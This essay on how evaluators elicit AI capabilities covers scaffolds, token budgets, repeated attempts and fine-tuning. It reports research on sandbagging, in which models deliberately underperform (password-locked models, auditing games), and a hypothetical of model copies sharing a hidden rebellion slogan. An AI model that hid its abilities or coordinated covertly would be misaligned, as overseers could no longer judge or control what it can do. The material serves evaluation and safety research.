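METR then tried its own improvements. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, had the agent propose eight actions at each step, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best one. The score rose to 38%, but this last gain was not statistically significant, because both scores had a margin of error of about plus or minus six points.

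METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they judge it. It also suggested, more tentatively, that further large gains are hard to get once a developer has done this competently. The support for this second conclusion is weak, and METR listed reasons why its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, sometimes dropping whole groups of tasks on which a trial agent never succeeded, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so the 5% starting point was probably too low.

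Other limits suggest that more effort would have uncovered more ability. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed one kind of training. METR also did not try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Finally, the tasks were not dangerous, and OpenAI had probably done less to improve its model at dangerous tasks, so there may be more room for easy gains on those.

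Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. If a team tests a model with a standard scaffold and it fails, the scaffold may be at fault.

In February, the nonprofit METR (2026) compared its general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. Neither tool did significantly better. When METR resampled its data to see how often the ranking would change, Claude Code beat the general scaffold in about half the samples with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% of them with GPT-5. The tools probably had no clear advantage because companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

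The choice of scaffold can still matter. METR's preliminary estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon in the Codex scaffold was under an hour, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of five models scored significantly lower on the same tasks after METR switched to new testing software. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR took this as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

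A more elaborate scaffold is not reliably better, so testers have to try several. All of this evidence comes from general scaffolds on a broad mix of tasks, mostly in software. It does not rule out a large gain from a scaffold that someone spends months building for one dangerous task.

### Longer runs

Testers usually cap the tokens an agent may use on an attempt. The count rises fast because a scaffold typically sends the model the record of its work so far at every step, and testers may count that text again each time. When the agent reaches the cap, the run ends and the testers record a failure, which may mean only that the agent hadn't finished.

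Extra running time hardly mattered in METR's 2024 study. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off before that limit. Agents of that period tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly cost more money.

That began to change in late 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. Each tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on its own private set of cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. The models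 solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In these tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Researchers call gains from extra computing at the time of use "inference scaling". AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. In this hypothetical example, the budget doubles between four and five times, so each doubling would add a little over five points. The next five points would take another doubling, or 50 million more tokens per attempt.

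An attempt at the 50-million limit was still fairly cheap, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but running many tasks several times each is expensive.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other fields and named the models. They compared ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026), on AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks. They treated a model's performance curve as flat if the gain from the last doubling of the token budget implied that a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point. None of the ten curves was flat at 50 million tokens.

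They also ran six models on five public benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, but they used only 12 of its problems, so each one is worth about eight points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Evaluators already give models large budgets on that benchmark, so most of the gain came at smaller budgets. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

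| Tests | Most tokens per attempt | Did scores level off? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4 agents, mixed tasks | 500,000 | Yes |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mostly software | 32 million | Nearly, with modest gains beyond 5 million |
| METR, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, mostly software | 32 million | Nearly, with little change from 8 million |
| McFadyen and colleagues, HealthBench | 10 million | Yes, for all six models |
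| McFadyen and colleagues, AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 50 million | No, for all ten models |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, suggests that longer runs help most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. When a program fails with an error message, the agent can try again. A model answering a medical question gets no such signal, so more time may produce more text without improving the answer.

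### When a flat curve is good evidence

A common way to set the token limit is to keep raising it until the score stops improving. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that this rule gives no answer if the score never stops improving. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example, scores kept rising at least up to 50 million tokens. Testers who stop while the score is still rising learn what the model can do with that many tokens, and they know that it could do more with a higher limit.

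A flat curve is better evidence of inability, but it can have different causes. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on tests of this kind and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on the same corporate network simulation, the oldest and the newest did level off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

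The scaffold can also limit how much an agent gains from more tokens. An agent that loses information from its early steps will stop making progress however many tokens it has left, and a better way of summarizing those steps might fix this. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a result of their own set-up that another scaffold might change.

Using the early part of a long run to estimate results at a small budget may understate how well an agent would do if it knew about the smaller limit. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and METR notes that agents may too. An agent that expects 50 million tokens might use its first 2 million differently than if 2 million were all it had. METR does not know how large this effect is.

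Any fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly as the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best recent models could complete tasks about 2 hours long with 80% reliability using 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long using 50 million.

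Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also have cost more in human labor, or they may be using more compute relative to the cost of human labor for the same task. The difference matters for setting a budget, because a limit of 10 million tokens may be generous for a task that takes a person an hour and far too low for one that takes a month. A limit proportional to the cost of human labor, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for automating its researchers, would grow with the task.

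AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Reliable predictions would help a good deal because the cost of the largest runs is growing quickly. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and a recent model made use of up to a billion tokens.

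Generous budgets can also make a test too easy to be useful. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking time horizons because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI says the cap understates what models can do. It is reasonable for comparing one model with the next, but a failure under it is not a sign that the model lacks the ability. METR has warned since May 2026 that its own estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

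### Repeated attempts

Testers can also spend tokens on starting again. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts give it about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 give it about 99%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 attempts.

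By the same formula, a few failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. METR runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success on each run will fail all six about 53% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost about $3,000 for one task at AISI's average of $10 per attempt.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so putting an average score into it can be badly misleading. If a model scores 1% on a set of tasks, it might have a 1% chance on each of them, or it might always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the rest. In the second case, repeated attempts would not raise the score. Real models fall in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had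 mixed results on the others.

The results of AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, show how far off the simple calculation can be. According to a summary by Kapoor and colleagues that METR quotes, AlphaCode solved almost nothing on the first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, solving 15% with 1,000 tries would have meant solving practically 100% with a million. Many of the problems must have been much harder for it than others, and it may have been unable to solve some at all.

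### Whether anyone can recognize the right answer

One success in a hundred attempts is valuable if the user can tell which one it is. Someone who wants a working program can run all hundred candidates and keep the one that passes the tests. AISI and Irregular recommend tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 1% succeed, a success costs $1,000 on average. Whether the ability is a concern then depends on whether anyone would pay that much for the result.

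If nobody can check the hundred answers, picking one at random brings the chance of being right back to 1%. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and at a success rate of 1% it probably doesn't. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. But where no automatic check existed, voting and trained scoring models stopped helping after several hundred attempts.

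McFadyen and colleagues directly measured the value of checking answers. In one version of their experiment, they told the model after each answer whether it was right and let it try again if it wasn't. In the other, they let it keep submitting answers but told it only that the answers had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, further tries added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Even the 9 points overstate the improvement, because the researchers gave credit if any of the answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

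They also compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Ten short runs raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Some of the newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, since a hard problem can need more than a tenth of the token budget. The large gains came on expert and medical questions, where an ordinary user would have the most trouble picking the right answer from the ten. A tester who reported 78% as the score a patient could get from the model would therefore be overstating its usefulness to that patient.

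Checking whether an attempt worked is often possible but slow, expensive or risky. A programmer can test a thousand versions of a program overnight, but someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks and costly materials to discover that one step was wrong, and a burglar who tries the wrong code may set off the alarm. An evaluation should therefore allow as many attempts as the reference party could realistically check, which may be far fewer than it could generate.

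Testers can also overestimate a model's ability by choosing the best result after the fact. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, nearly four times that of the model itself. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that came close to that level with only one attempt at each task, because the composite benefits from every agent's luck.

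To guard against luck, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of the model's runs succeeded. With five runs, a model that has a 50% chance of success on each will pass this test about 81% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will pass about once in a thousand. The rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but it would be wrong for an evaluator worried about an attacker who can quickly check the results and afford 460 attempts.

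## How much fine-tuning uncovers an ability known to be there

Unlike better prompts, better tools and longer runs, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Evaluators turn to it when they suspect that a model has an ability no prompt has brought out. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 50 good demonstrations of a task and it still fails. The model may lack the ability, or 50 demonstrations may have been too few to bring it out, and the score is the same either way. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one from behavior alone.

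So the team has to check its budget on a different model, one with a hidden ability that the team already knows about. An editor can test how careful a proofreader is by planting twenty errors in a text and counting how many the proofreader marks. Researchers have done much the same with language models.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) planted hidden abilities in models and tried to recover them. Natural cases, such as GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, would be better evidence, but the researchers knew of too few for a systematic study. A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a particular string and badly when it doesn't. Researchers who have the password can measure the hidden ability directly, then see how much of it they can recover without the password.

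The main worry behind this work is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Testers can often find a bug or a clumsy scaffold by reading the records of failed runs, but a sandbagging model's failures may look like real inability, so testers have no particular reason to keep trying. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, gave two reasons to study password-locked models: to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organization could hide what its models can do.

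### Locking a model and unlocking it again

Greenblatt and colleagues started with a fairly capable open model of about seven billion weights and a much weaker one, usually of one billion. They trained the capable model on two sets of examples:

> password + problem → a strong answer
>
> problem alone → the weak model's answer

The strong answers mostly came from a copy of the capable model with extra training on the task. The finished model imitated both sources, so without the password it performed roughly like the weak model.

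They did this for four main tasks: writing short programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining what was wrong with a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on a few good demonstrations from elsewhere, such as solutions by GPT-4, repeating the same examples many times.

| Task | Good demonstrations needed | How much of the hidden ability came back |
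|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | A handful | Nearly all |
| Competition maths | A handful | Nearly all |
| Multiple-choice questions | A few hundred | Nearly all |
| Critiques of faulty programs | A handful, after which more did not help | Well short of all |

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed more, perhaps because each demonstration gives the model so little evidence that it should now answer well. A forty-line program provides hundreds of tokens of that evidence, while a multiple-choice answer is one letter, which is also easy to memorize. A budget of 100 demonstrations may therefore be far more than one task needs and too small for another.

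On the critique task, fine-tuning the locked model on reference critiques could not restore its full ability, because reinforcement learning had made the strong model better at critiques than imitating those references could have made it. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own critiques recovered almost all of that ability. A real evaluator has no samples of a model's hidden best work, and would see only a score that stopped rising after a few demonstrations, just as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability.

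Demonstrations from one part of a subject often unlocked the rest. Training on one branch of maths recovered ability in the others, and the effect also carried over between maths and programming in a model that the researchers had locked on both. This could help an evaluator who can write demonstrations only for the harmless parts of a dangerous subject. Demonstrations were much less effective when they came from a domain where the researchers had never locked the model.

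Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning to try to recover only abilities that some prompt could have elicited, even if nobody knew that prompt. They count a model as having an ability if the model shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Their method is less informative about what an attacker with the weights could do, because the attacker can also train the model to do things that no prompt could have elicited.

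### When nobody can supply good answers

Evaluators often can't get good demonstrations, especially if the model is better at the task than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues tried fine-tuning the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. The researchers thought this result weakened Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous abilities.

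If testers can't write a good answer but can recognize one, they can use reinforcement learning. In the version that Greenblatt and colleagues describe most fully, the model attempts 640 problems in each round, and the researchers train it on the best 64 answers. They ran 50 rounds, which required 32,000 graded answers, whereas a handful of demonstrations had unlocked the same tasks. The graded answers may still cost less than four expert demonstrations if a program does the grading, but few teams could afford to have a person grade that many.

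Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques, provided that the locked model already got enough answers right without the password. It did worse on maths, because the weak model there was so bad that the locked model imitating it rarely reached a correct solution. It recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, so if a locked model is right once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 640 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer to reward.

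*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports what happens when the graders are weak too. The design and figures here come from The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, the open model from OpenAI's worst-case study, to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, and it did so in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to recover its real ability in olympiad maths, science and programming, using ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

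| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B, on maths | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no improvement in nearly all runs |
| Imitating a weak supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak supervisor. Training the model to imitate poor answers first broke its habit of answering badly, so it then produced some correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that the two methods together often worked faster than reinforcement learning alone. So the shortfall they saw with weak demonstrations is a limit of imitation, and a team that can also grade answers may be able to overcome it.

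The recovery depended on training that looked like ordinary use. When the model could tell the two apart, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science. The tasks were also short, with one answer each. The Decoder notes that a model working through a long project could underperform at many more points without anyone noticing.

### Harder locks and other keys

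Abilities hidden behind a password are arguably easy to uncover. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested models designed to make this harder. These "circuit-broken" models were password-locked models trained further so that their activations (the values a model computes on the way to an answer) also differed when the password was missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but steering, which adds fixed values to the activations while the model runs, could not. For writing programs, only fine-tuning worked.

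Fine-tuning on a small budget does not always work so well. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the models from the 2025 study on a small number of correct demonstrations. They also tried five worked examples in the prompt and a method of their own, which finds the components inside the model whose coordination changes most when the model underperforms and trains only small adjustments to those. The table shows how often the models then answered correctly.

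| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning | Adjusting selected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 58% | 28% | 52% |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51% | 18% | 52% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 27% | 58% | 57% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28% | 29% | 39% |

On the password-locked models, full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did much worse than showing the model five examples. This probably doesn't contradict the 2024 study, because the tests here were multiple-choice, and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred demonstrations for that format. The results fit less well with the idea that some locks are simply harder than others. Full fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken models, which were supposed to be more robust, than on the ordinary password-locked ones.

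Small-budget fine-tuning also gave erratic results. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform, then fine-tuned each on four demonstrations, repeating the procedure five times. Qwen3-32B averaged 77% on a set of grade-school science questions, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. A team that fine-tuned once and got an unlucky run could have concluded that the model knew very little science. The spread narrowed with more demonstrations, but a team using only four should do several training runs.

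Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities without training the model. They compared a model's activations when it was underperforming and when it was not, and found the direction in which the two differed. They then set the activations' value along that direction to its level when the model was not underperforming, rather than adding the same amount every time, as steering does. Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did, using as few as two to five pairs of examples.

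Each pair has to include a case of the model answering honestly, though, and Le and colleagues used the password to get those cases from the password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Le and colleagues suggest that an honest prompt or a few honest examples could replace the password, but that assumes someone has already got the model to try.

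The method failed on circuit-broken models. It also needed a new direction for each way of hiding an ability, because the direction that unlocked a model instructed to underperform had almost nothing in common with the one that unlocked a model trained to underperform. This suggests that success in uncovering an ability hidden one way is limited evidence that the method will uncover an ability hidden another way.

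### An auditing game

In all these experiments, the people trying to unlock an ability knew it was there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) withheld that information. One team prepared five models for a trial game and five for a harder final. Each game had two sandbaggers and three harmless models, and a second team had to work out which were which.

The sandbaggers in the final game, Cedar and Oak, both came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on many kinds of task unless its prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation. Some of the models also had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators, such as overusing double negatives.

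With 160 hours and no training allowed, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying prompts, and concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model, but chose to use one per task. After fine-tuning, Cedar scored higher on every task they tried than it had with its password, and they correctly changed their minds about Cedar.

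The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. They never trained Oak, which was sandbagging, on a hacking exercise, only on other tasks. When its hacking didn't improve, they lowered their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, which counted as clearing it under the rules of the game. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one successful hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

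The same training also raised some harmless models' scores. One, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. In a tic-tac-toe test, many models scored nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could replay the game they had seen. Oak gained 35 points, but the password raised its score by only 13, so training added more than Oak was known to be hiding. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would inflate the gains slightly. A large gain after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train away possible sandbagging on the tasks they are testing, whether or not they can detect it.

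The investigators trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, as developers do to make helpful-only versions. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbaggers did no better, and scores on most tasks dropped. A helpful-only model can therefore answer a question without giving its best answer. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, often using data closer to the tasks in question.

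The study covered only ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often fine-tuning finds or misses hidden abilities. It does show that success depends heavily on choosing the right tasks to train on.

### What a small budget takes for granted

The usual argument for why four demonstrations can be enough is that a sandbagging model still has the whole ability and is following a simple extra rule, such as "do badly here". Training only has to remove that rule, just as a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The argument is plausible, and the experiments with good demonstrations support it, but it depends on three assumptions.

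Fine-tuning can uncover an ability only if the model underperforms on the training tasks. If it does its best on them, training has nothing to correct. Suppose a developer writes ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one. That task has an even chance of landing in the test set, and the model would then never be trained on it. A random split of thousands of tasks would be reassuring, but dangerous tasks take a lot of work to write. Oak is a small example of this problem.

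Training also has to penalize the underperformance, so the demonstrator or grader must be able to tell the model's best work from something worse. That is harder when human methods suit the model badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained on human demonstrations might check less often and do worse as a result. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but it may never try the good ones if there are very many possible methods.

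Finally, a few examples must be enough to remove the problem, and they may not be if the model underperforms only rarely. A model that holds back on one training task in a hundred loses very little reward overall, so training only weakly discourages this. Holding back so rarely may not matter for an average score, but it matters a great deal if it happens on the dangerous task.

Some abilities may be out of reach of this kind of training. Suppose a future model can learn a new job over a month of work, an ability it acquired as a by-product of training on tasks that lasted a few days. Testers who can't run training on month-long tasks have no direct way to elicit this ability. Training on demonstrations may also fail for models that reason in ways people can't write down. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* considers models that use English idiosyncratically in their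 written reasoning, or that don't reason in words at all, and concludes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning would not be possible with them. Taylor and colleagues raise the milder concern that imitating another model's answers could harm the distinctive reasoning styles of current reasoning models.

Most of these failures don't require the model to be cunning. A capable enough model might also resist its own training, which a model with a simple password lock does not do.

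### Planted abilities and natural ones

Experiments with locked models show that a given fine-tuning budget recovers abilities that researchers have planted, but nobody has shown that it recovers natural ones at a similar rate. An editor who tests a proofreader by planting twenty errors faces the same limit. If the planted errors are misspellings and the author's real mistakes are wrong dates, the editor learns little about how well the proofreader finds the real mistakes.

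There are good reasons to think planted abilities are easier to recover. Training a model to have a password lock repeatedly reinforces the strong behavior, since the model has to produce it whenever the password appears. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this makes the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. Their weak models had also learned by imitating the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point that a natural case might lack.

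The locks can also be weak. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the same weak model that the lock imitated. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, yet scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Researchers have since removed planted behaviors from many test models with unrelated training, such as teaching the model to talk like a pirate. If almost any training can disturb a lock, then recovery after four good demonstrations is partly due to the weakness of the lock.

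Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much this matters by training very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task before they were locked, and others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. This is mildly reassuring, but the models had only 18 million weights and a toy task. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to underperform whenever it seemed to be under evaluation, without a password. Their method unlocked it almost completely, which is also somewhat reassuring, although this model too had been deliberately trained to sandbag.

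A natural latent ability may also be unfinished, whereas a locked model has a complete skill that it can use in full as soon as the password appears. A model trained on many chemistry texts that has never planned a synthesis may have most of the parts of the skill but no practice in combining them. In that case there may be no simple rule, like the password check, that four demonstrations could remove.

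The slides for the 2024 study, *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, suggest that these results should make people moderately less worried about sandbagging on tasks where testers have good demonstrations, and a little less worried where testers can only judge answers. That seems about right. The tests are more useful for rejecting a fine-tuning budget than for approving one. If a team's fine-tuning can't recover an ability locked behind a simple password, the team should not trust it to rule out anything subtler, while success shows only that the budget is enough for an easy case. The team could add a margin, but the factor of two to four comes from toy models, and there is no such figure for natural abilities. When a budget is too small to uncover a natural ability, nobody can count the miss until someone else gets the model to do the task.

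## Telling whether training revealed an ability or taught it

A fine-tuning budget can also be too large. If testers fine-tune a model on a billion tokens of virology papers, its score on a virology test will probably rise a lot, perhaps even if the same papers were in its pretraining data. The testers can't tell from the higher score whether the original model had the knowledge.

How much this distinction matters depends on whose effort the testing budget is meant to represent. Someone who steals a model's weights to work on viruses will train the model on virology if that helps, whether the training reveals an ability or teaches it. Testers concerned about such a thief need to know whether the thief could get the data and pay for the training. The distinction matters much more when testers are concerned about what a model might do unasked, because the deployed model hasn't had their extra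 training and so cannot use an ability that the training created.

### Checkable tasks and the 1% budget

In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) says it may be true, with rare exceptions, that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, they can use existing training techniques to get the model to do it. The claim covers models that are not wildly superhuman, including those that underperform without intending to, for instance because they have no information about their own ability.

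Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. No human knows how to hack a certain computer, and only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on its screen. A model can do this but would rather do almost anything else. If the hypothesis is right, people can probably train it to produce the banana.

The argument in favor is that the model already has the knowledge, and training can use the results of the check to bring it out. But reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with models locked to produce random text. Nobody can write a demonstration either, because nobody knows how to hack the computer. Carlsmith therefore also states a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do and so can demonstrate.

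A model that wanted to sandbag would need to judge which tasks people cannot demonstrate. If it guessed wrong, they could train it on demonstrations, which might change the motives it was trying to protect. That risk could deter it from sandbagging, though Carlsmith points out that the deterrent would then be the model's uncertainty rather than the power of training. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one commenter imagined a case without this uncertainty, in which copies of a model share a secret slogan that tells them to rebel. People could check whether a model had produced the slogan by watching how another copy reacted to the output. But to keep the slogan from ever coming up in training, the model would only have to make it extremely unlikely in its outputs.

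Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and another commenter doubted that it had a clear meaning. If "capable" means that a little fine-tuning gets the model to do the task, as papers had tended to define it, then the hypothesis is close to true by definition. Without that definition, it is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. Suppose a model cost $100 million to pretrain. An evaluator spends $1,000 on fine-tuning and gets a success rate of 50%, and someone else later spends $1 million and gets 95%. The larger spend may have revealed an ability the evaluator missed, or it may have created one.

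A third participant suggested using two budgets:

- A model is capable of a task if it would start doing it after fine-tuning on a small hypothetical dataset, of perhaps 1,000 demonstrations at most.
- People can get the model to do the task if they could manage it by any method with a large budget, perhaps 1% of the cost of pretraining.

The small dataset can be one that nobody alive could write, as long as it is the kind that people who knew how to do the task would produce without tailoring it to the model. With two budgets, the hypothesis is no longer a tautology, because it now claims that people who can only check the task will, with a large effort, find any ability that a few good demonstrations would have revealed. For models that might be able to resist their own training, the commenter proposed a different definition, under which a model is capable of a task if it would do the task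 when that served its goals.

Training on the 1% budget could itself teach the model the ability, as the person who proposed the budget accepted. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, 1% is 100 billion tokens, which is as much code as it took to turn GPT into Codex. A model that succeeds with that budget therefore may not have had the ability beforehand. Failure is more informative, because if the hypothesis is right, a model that still fails after so much effort did not have the ability.

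The budget is also too large to use often, since 1% of pretraining for each of 1,000 abilities adds up to ten times pretraining itself. The proposer hoped that sandbagging on many tasks would have a single cause, so that training it out on ten randomly chosen abilities would also remove it from the others. The results from Oak, the sandbagging model in the auditing game, are discouraging, because training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking. However, the investigators used only one demonstration per task, which is far less than 1% of pretraining.

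### Counting the bits

The amount of money spent and the number of demonstrations used measure what testers put into training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes a way to measure how much the model absorbed from it.

The measure uses the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. If that probability is p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p. A right answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, one with a probability of one quarter costs two, and one that the model was certain of costs nothing. Testers record the loss on each of n training examples just before the model trains on it, add up these losses, and subtract n times the finished model's average loss on new examples:

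> EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i when the model first sees it, and L is the final loss on new examples of the same kind. If training goes over the examples more than once, the later passes can lower L, but they add no terms to the sum.

This is called a description length because the losses also measure the length of a message in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code that takes fewer bits for answers to which the model gives higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way. The first part of the formula is the total number of bits Alice sends. The second part is the number she would need for n answers if both had the finished model from the start. The difference is the number of extra bits she sends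 because the model is still learning. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the generalizable information that training moved from the data into the model.

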